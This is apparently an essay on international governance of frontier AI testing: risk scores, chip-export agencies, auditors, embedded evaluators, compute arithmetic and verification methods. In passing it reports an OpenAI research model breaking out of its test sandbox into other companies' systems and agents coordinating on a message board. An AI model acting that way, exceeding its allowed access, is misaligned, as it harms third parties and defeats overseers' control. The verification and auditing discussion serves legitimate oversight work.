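ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". C is the model's effective training compute, A is how freely it can act, and R is how many systems and users it could affect, with A and R running from 0 to 1. A fully sandboxed model has an R near zero, so even a very capable one would be rated almost harmless. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for any model above a certain capability level. With C at 5 × 10^26, A at 1 and an invented minimum of 0.05 for R, the score is 2.5 × 10^25 instead of zero.

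That correction is sensible. In July, OpenAI's research model got into another company's production systems, even though it was meant to have almost no reach outside its test environment. An R based on what the tester intended would have been badly wrong.

A second score counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the tester's independence and access. Mehta's illustrative weights for access are 1.0 for full internals, 0.7 for permission to train the model further, and 0.2 for black-box access. If an independent institute spent 1,000 hours testing a model, its work would count as 200 hours with black-box access and 700 hours with permission to train the model further. A developer that wanted a better score would therefore have a reason to give testers more access.

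Mehta presents the scheme as a voluntary pilot that might later become law. In the United States it would rely on CAISI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, neither of which has a mandate to demand incident reports. A country with weak oversight could decline to appoint a coordinator, so the scheme is better suited to helping willing governments warn each other than to covering those that refuse to take part.

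### An agency that controls access to chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert civilian material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar exchange, in which countries would accept inspections of their AI development and get access to chips.

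Each government would first make developers announce large training runs, assess their risks and accept audits of their data centres. Later, it might also require developers to get approval before starting a run, as regulators do for rocket launches. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Each of these chips would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners claimed.

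Chips suit this purpose because few companies can make them. According to Belfield, each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A country like Malaysia, which hosts large data centres but depends on imported chips, would have a strong reason to comply. The United States already restricts chip exports, mainly to hold back China, so Belfield's plan would use an existing tool for a different purpose.

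Others would give an agency stronger powers. OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority modelled on the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, as Regroup Playbook recounts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold. Above it, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Today's International Network includes several such institutes but has no power to pause development.

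The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has the most restrictive plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban research leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Article III* (If Anyone Builds It), part of a draft treaty with a similar aim, gives the treaty's agency a conference of all member states, an executive council and a technical secretariat. MIRI's plan would allow existing AI applications to continue, so it mainly targets future models and would not deal with a current model in a badly sealed sandbox.

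#### Military work

An agency with access to data centres would soon come across military secrets. The nuclear powers can keep their weapons programmes out of IAEA inspections partly because military and civilian sites are often separate. However, a single data centre can train a commercial model and test a military one on the same day.

Belfield's partial reply is that auditors could receive anonymised reports of how heavily a data centre uses its chips, without learning what the chips compute. A defence ministry might tolerate that for training, but the reports would not help check a military hacking test, because the inspector would need to see how the ministry had isolated the test and what the agent could reach. The usual solution is to exempt military work, but this leaves out some of the most dangerous tests, so the objection still lacks a good answer.

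### Consortiums and auditors

Some proposals start with companies and testers because treaties take so long. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a body that would decide which tests matter most, assign them to evaluators and accredit those evaluators. The consortium would also help its members respond together when a test reveals a serious danger.

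Part of the argument for a consortium is that it would simplify communication. If each of six developers, ten evaluators and ten governments dealt directly with every member of the other two groups, they would need 6 × 10 + 6 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 220 separate links. With a consortium in the middle, they would need 26. This would save effort, and a warning from one test could reach everyone quickly.

A developer could join the consortium even if its government had no interest in testing, which is an advantage over a treaty. A Chinese or Emirati company might accept accredited evaluators because its customers wanted them. But the consortium couldn't compel a company to join, and its developer members might resist tests that made their products look dangerous.

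Independent auditing is meant to address that second problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders verify companies' safety claims using non-public information. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, secures its information and makes decisions about safety, so an audit would cover much more than a capability test does. An auditor with this remit could have asked why OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue in June.

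Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is about as good as current practice gets, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more private information, so that they depend less on what the company tells them. The most advanced developers should reach it soon.
- **Level 3** goes further but isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
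- **Level 4** isn't feasible yet either. At this level auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

Even a good audit today can't rule out that a company is hiding something important. The levels still help, because a foreign government could at least see how much the auditor took on trust.

AI companies often pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, standard contract terms, and new ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. These proposals are a serious response to the worry that companies will capture their auditors, but Brundage's co-authors include people from METR and Apollo Research,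 and organisations like these would gain work and influence from the plan.

The White House accord of September 2026 provides for auditing without those protections. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. Companies choose their own auditor, who needs no licence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this flexibility as a strength, and adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke its public promise. If so, the accord would have slightly more force than its voluntary status suggests, at least over companies under the commission's jurisdiction.

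### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay committing Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators, who come from an outside organisation but work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Regroup Playbook reports that frontier companies have since begun to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of staff.

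An embedded evaluator could see things that a visiting one would miss. One with access to OpenAI's internal messages in the spring might have learned of the agents' message board weeks before the break-in. An embedded evaluator would also stay on after the final report was due, and would have less trouble with a model that changed every few days.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, notes that the Pentagon already has government staff inside weapons contractors' plants to oversee production as it happens. It proposes that independent examiners do the same at AI developers, with federal agencies setting hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. Those examiners would have legal backing, whereas under the September pledges, an evaluator who saw a dangerous test could complain, and perhaps publish, but the company would still decide whether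 to stop.

Amodei proposed legal powers for the government in a sequel published on 30 November. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative blog, lists his five principles for legislation. They include mandatory testing by government agencies or by testers those agencies license, and risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Under these principles, the government could block training and internal use as well as release. This would cover the research model that broke into Hugging Face, even though OpenAI never meant to sell that model.

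Hot Air argues that the plan would hand control of the industry to auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It offers little proof that these ties would decide the outcome, but the general danger is real because few people understand these tests, many of them have worked for or with the developers, and a company that helps write the rules can favour rules it can easily meet. Brundage and colleagues' safeguards would reduce this risk if an embedded evaluator had to follow them, but a company's voluntary pledge doesn't create that obligation.

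Embedding evaluators in a company can extend oversight across borders more easily than a treaty can. If the contract covers all of the company's tests, the evaluator may inspect a contractor in another country without new powers from that country's government. Local secrecy law could still restrict the inspection. The arrangement also covers only companies that agree to it, so far those under the heaviest public scrutiny.

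### An American standard first

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants the United States to move first. He proposes a part-public, part-private body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He believes the rest of the world would then sign up, according to a leader in The Economist. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the idea.

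Other plans for a national framework could serve as the American starting point. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), for instance, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety and build on what state laws have in common.

This route is quicker than negotiating a treaty and would cover most of the leading developers from the start. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to follow the standard. Foreign governments that wanted American models or chips would also have to follow it if Washington made that a condition.

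But Washington might set conditions unrelated to safety. The Economist expects both America and China to restrict access to their models for economic and strategic reasons too, and says that America could one day exploit its allies' dependence on AI. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, asks what happens to a country that America cuts off: "Are your factories going to still run?" A government worried about this may build its own data centres and keep open-weight models ready, which would leave it with less need to follow American rules.

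Foreign governments can't adopt testing criteria that the White House won't publish. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests borrowing an approach from export controls. Regulators have long published the thresholds that trigger an export review, such as the strength of an encryption key, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified. With a similar public threshold for AI, other countries could see which models to test without the government publishing details that could help someone attack a power station.

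### When a major power refuses

Every proposal that uses chips as the incentive needs American cooperation, because American companies design the best ones. If the United States refused, the sanction would largely disappear for every other country too. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control important parts of the supply chain and could in theory jointly impose their own conditions, but all three have strong reasons to avoid a dispute with the United States.

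President Trump opposes binding AI rules. Congress could pass them anyway, but Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* calculates that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats will have at least 250 and 56. Wiblin is more hopeful about measures that both parties already like, such as stricter chip controls, which he thinks would strengthen America's negotiating position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China.

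China might refuse as well. Chip controls can slow its developers, but China makes its own chips, has stocks of foreign ones and trains models that are only months behind the leading ones. It could therefore do without a deal that Malaysia would accept.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They consider three options for AI: stopping its spread, verified limits, and an international monopoly on developing it. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but could require states to give up some sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell which option is most feasible.

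*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists factors that affect whether agreements are feasible, including clarity about what is forbidden, the ability to check compliance and the number of countries that must join. An agreement on large training runs would need fairly few countries, since few have enough chips, but one on contract testing would be harder to reach because almost any country could host the tests and would therefore have to join.

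Supporters of a treaty usually reply that willing countries can begin without the others. There is some support for this. Regroup Playbook reports that Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, and that more than 30 countries backed a declaration to keep AI under human direction. Such a group could agree on rules for test sites in its own territory, but it couldn't make either of the two leading powers follow them, and the proposals don't convincingly address this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the political will for its plan does not yet exist.

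### What leaves a trace

If the powers did sign, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied earlier security agreements, including cases where states broke them, and draw lessons about robust verification and effective enforcement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, a November article in Just Security, are optimistic about AI. The two law professors argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. Regroup Playbook, by contrast, calls nuclear-style verification of AI "nearly impossible". Who is right depends on the activity, because some activities leave far more evidence than others:

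| Activity | What it leaves behind | Who can notice without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines, chip orders | Satellite operators, chip suppliers, customs officers |
| A large training run | Months of heavy work on many linked chips | Few people, unless the operator reports usage |
| A sandboxed test | Logs, network settings, what staff remember | Usually nobody |
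| A test that goes wrong | Signs of intrusion on somebody else's computers | The victim, if it looks |

#### The size of a training run

A little arithmetic shows why training is hard to hide. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 operations that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. With chips that sustain 40% of 10^15 operations a second, as before, the number needed is

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 160,000

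If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the total is about 225 megawatts. That is more than a fifth of the planned Stargate UAE site. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Work | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| The same run in 360 days | 40,000 | 56 MW |
| 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
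| 10^25 operations in 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| A test with one copy of a large model | About 4 | About 0.01 MW |

The last row is based on a model like Z.AI's with 750 billion parameters, which fits on four newer chips. A test with a thousand agents would need more chips, but one set can serve many agents at once. Even if every agent had four chips to itself, the test would use 4,000 chips, a fortieth of the number used in the training run.

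Satellite images and power records can show that a country has a data centre big enough for the largest training run, but not what the centre is being used for, because 160,000 chips may draw about as much power answering customers' questions as they do in training. A developer might also spread a training run over ten ordinary-looking sites if the connections between them were fast enough. Inspectors would need to combine power data with chip registries and reports of how the chips are used.

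Belfield describes one way to check those reports. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and each must return a solution within a set time. A chip that returns its solution late may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Random checks detect large violations much more easily than small ones. Suppose a developer secretly uses 10% of a declared data centre's chips for training. An auditor who checks 29 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those used for training, since 1 − 0.9^29 is about 0.95. If only four chips out of 160,000 are running a dangerous test, the auditor would have to check about 84,000 for the same chance. Even finding one of the four would prove little, because a chip running a test looks much like a chip serving a customer.

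#### If training needs fewer chips

All of this depends on frontier models needing enormous amounts of computation, as Belfield assumed they would. He thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030, and said that better algorithms, or training spread over distant sites, would weaken his case considerably.

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 160,000 chips today would need about 53,000 after one year, 18,000 after two and 6,000 after three. Those 6,000 chips would draw about 8 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres use.

 

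A treaty could lower its threshold each year to keep up, but then it would cover many more companies. Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they only affect a few frontier systems, which would leave older dangers below the threshold. MIRI's plan would address the problem more directly by banning research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing this would mean policing what researchers think about and write down, which is harder than monitoring data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that new development methods could make their agreement less effective.

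In an October 2026 paper, a group of researchers proposed "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Two of the researchers are interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would make only these chips during a pause of perhaps ten years. People could still run dangerous tests on them, because testing a model means running it. The designers could make the chips run only approved models, but somebody would have to test each model in a safe sandbox before approving it.

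#### Finding an unsafe test

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats a dispute over nuclear inspections in early 1963 as a warning for AI. The United States wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests to allow seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, but an underground one could look like an earthquake. The treaty that the two countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

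An AI treaty could easily limit large training runs without covering sandboxed testing. Chip counts and power data may reveal a large training run, but inspectors need on-site access, logs or a whistleblower to learn about sandboxed tests.

On-site access raises fears of leaks because the logs of a hacking test may contain working attacks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Software could also summarise material too sensitive to share. These measures should work fairly well for checking containment, because an inspector can confirm that a sandbox is offline without reading the attack it contains. The inspector would need to see much more of the secret material to judge whether the model is dangerous.

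A company that tests AI models could alter its logs before an inspection. To make such changes detectable, it could compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs and give it to the inspector. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal what the logs contain, but if the company later changed a log, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint. This method can't detect tests that the company never logged.

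*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building agents that refuse to break a treaty, because states may find monitoring unacceptable. This might help with agents in ordinary use, but it is a poor safeguard for tests in which the evaluator has removed the model's refusals. A state that wanted to cheat could also train an agent without the restriction.

Whistleblowers can report an unlogged test, and protecting them requires few resources. Wiblin thinks protections for AI staff might win large majorities in Congress. These protections would do less for an engineer in a country that jails people for revealing state secrets, or for a contractor's employee who doesn't know which foreign authority to call. An international agency could at least offer one confidential address for such reports, even before any state agreed to admit inspectors.
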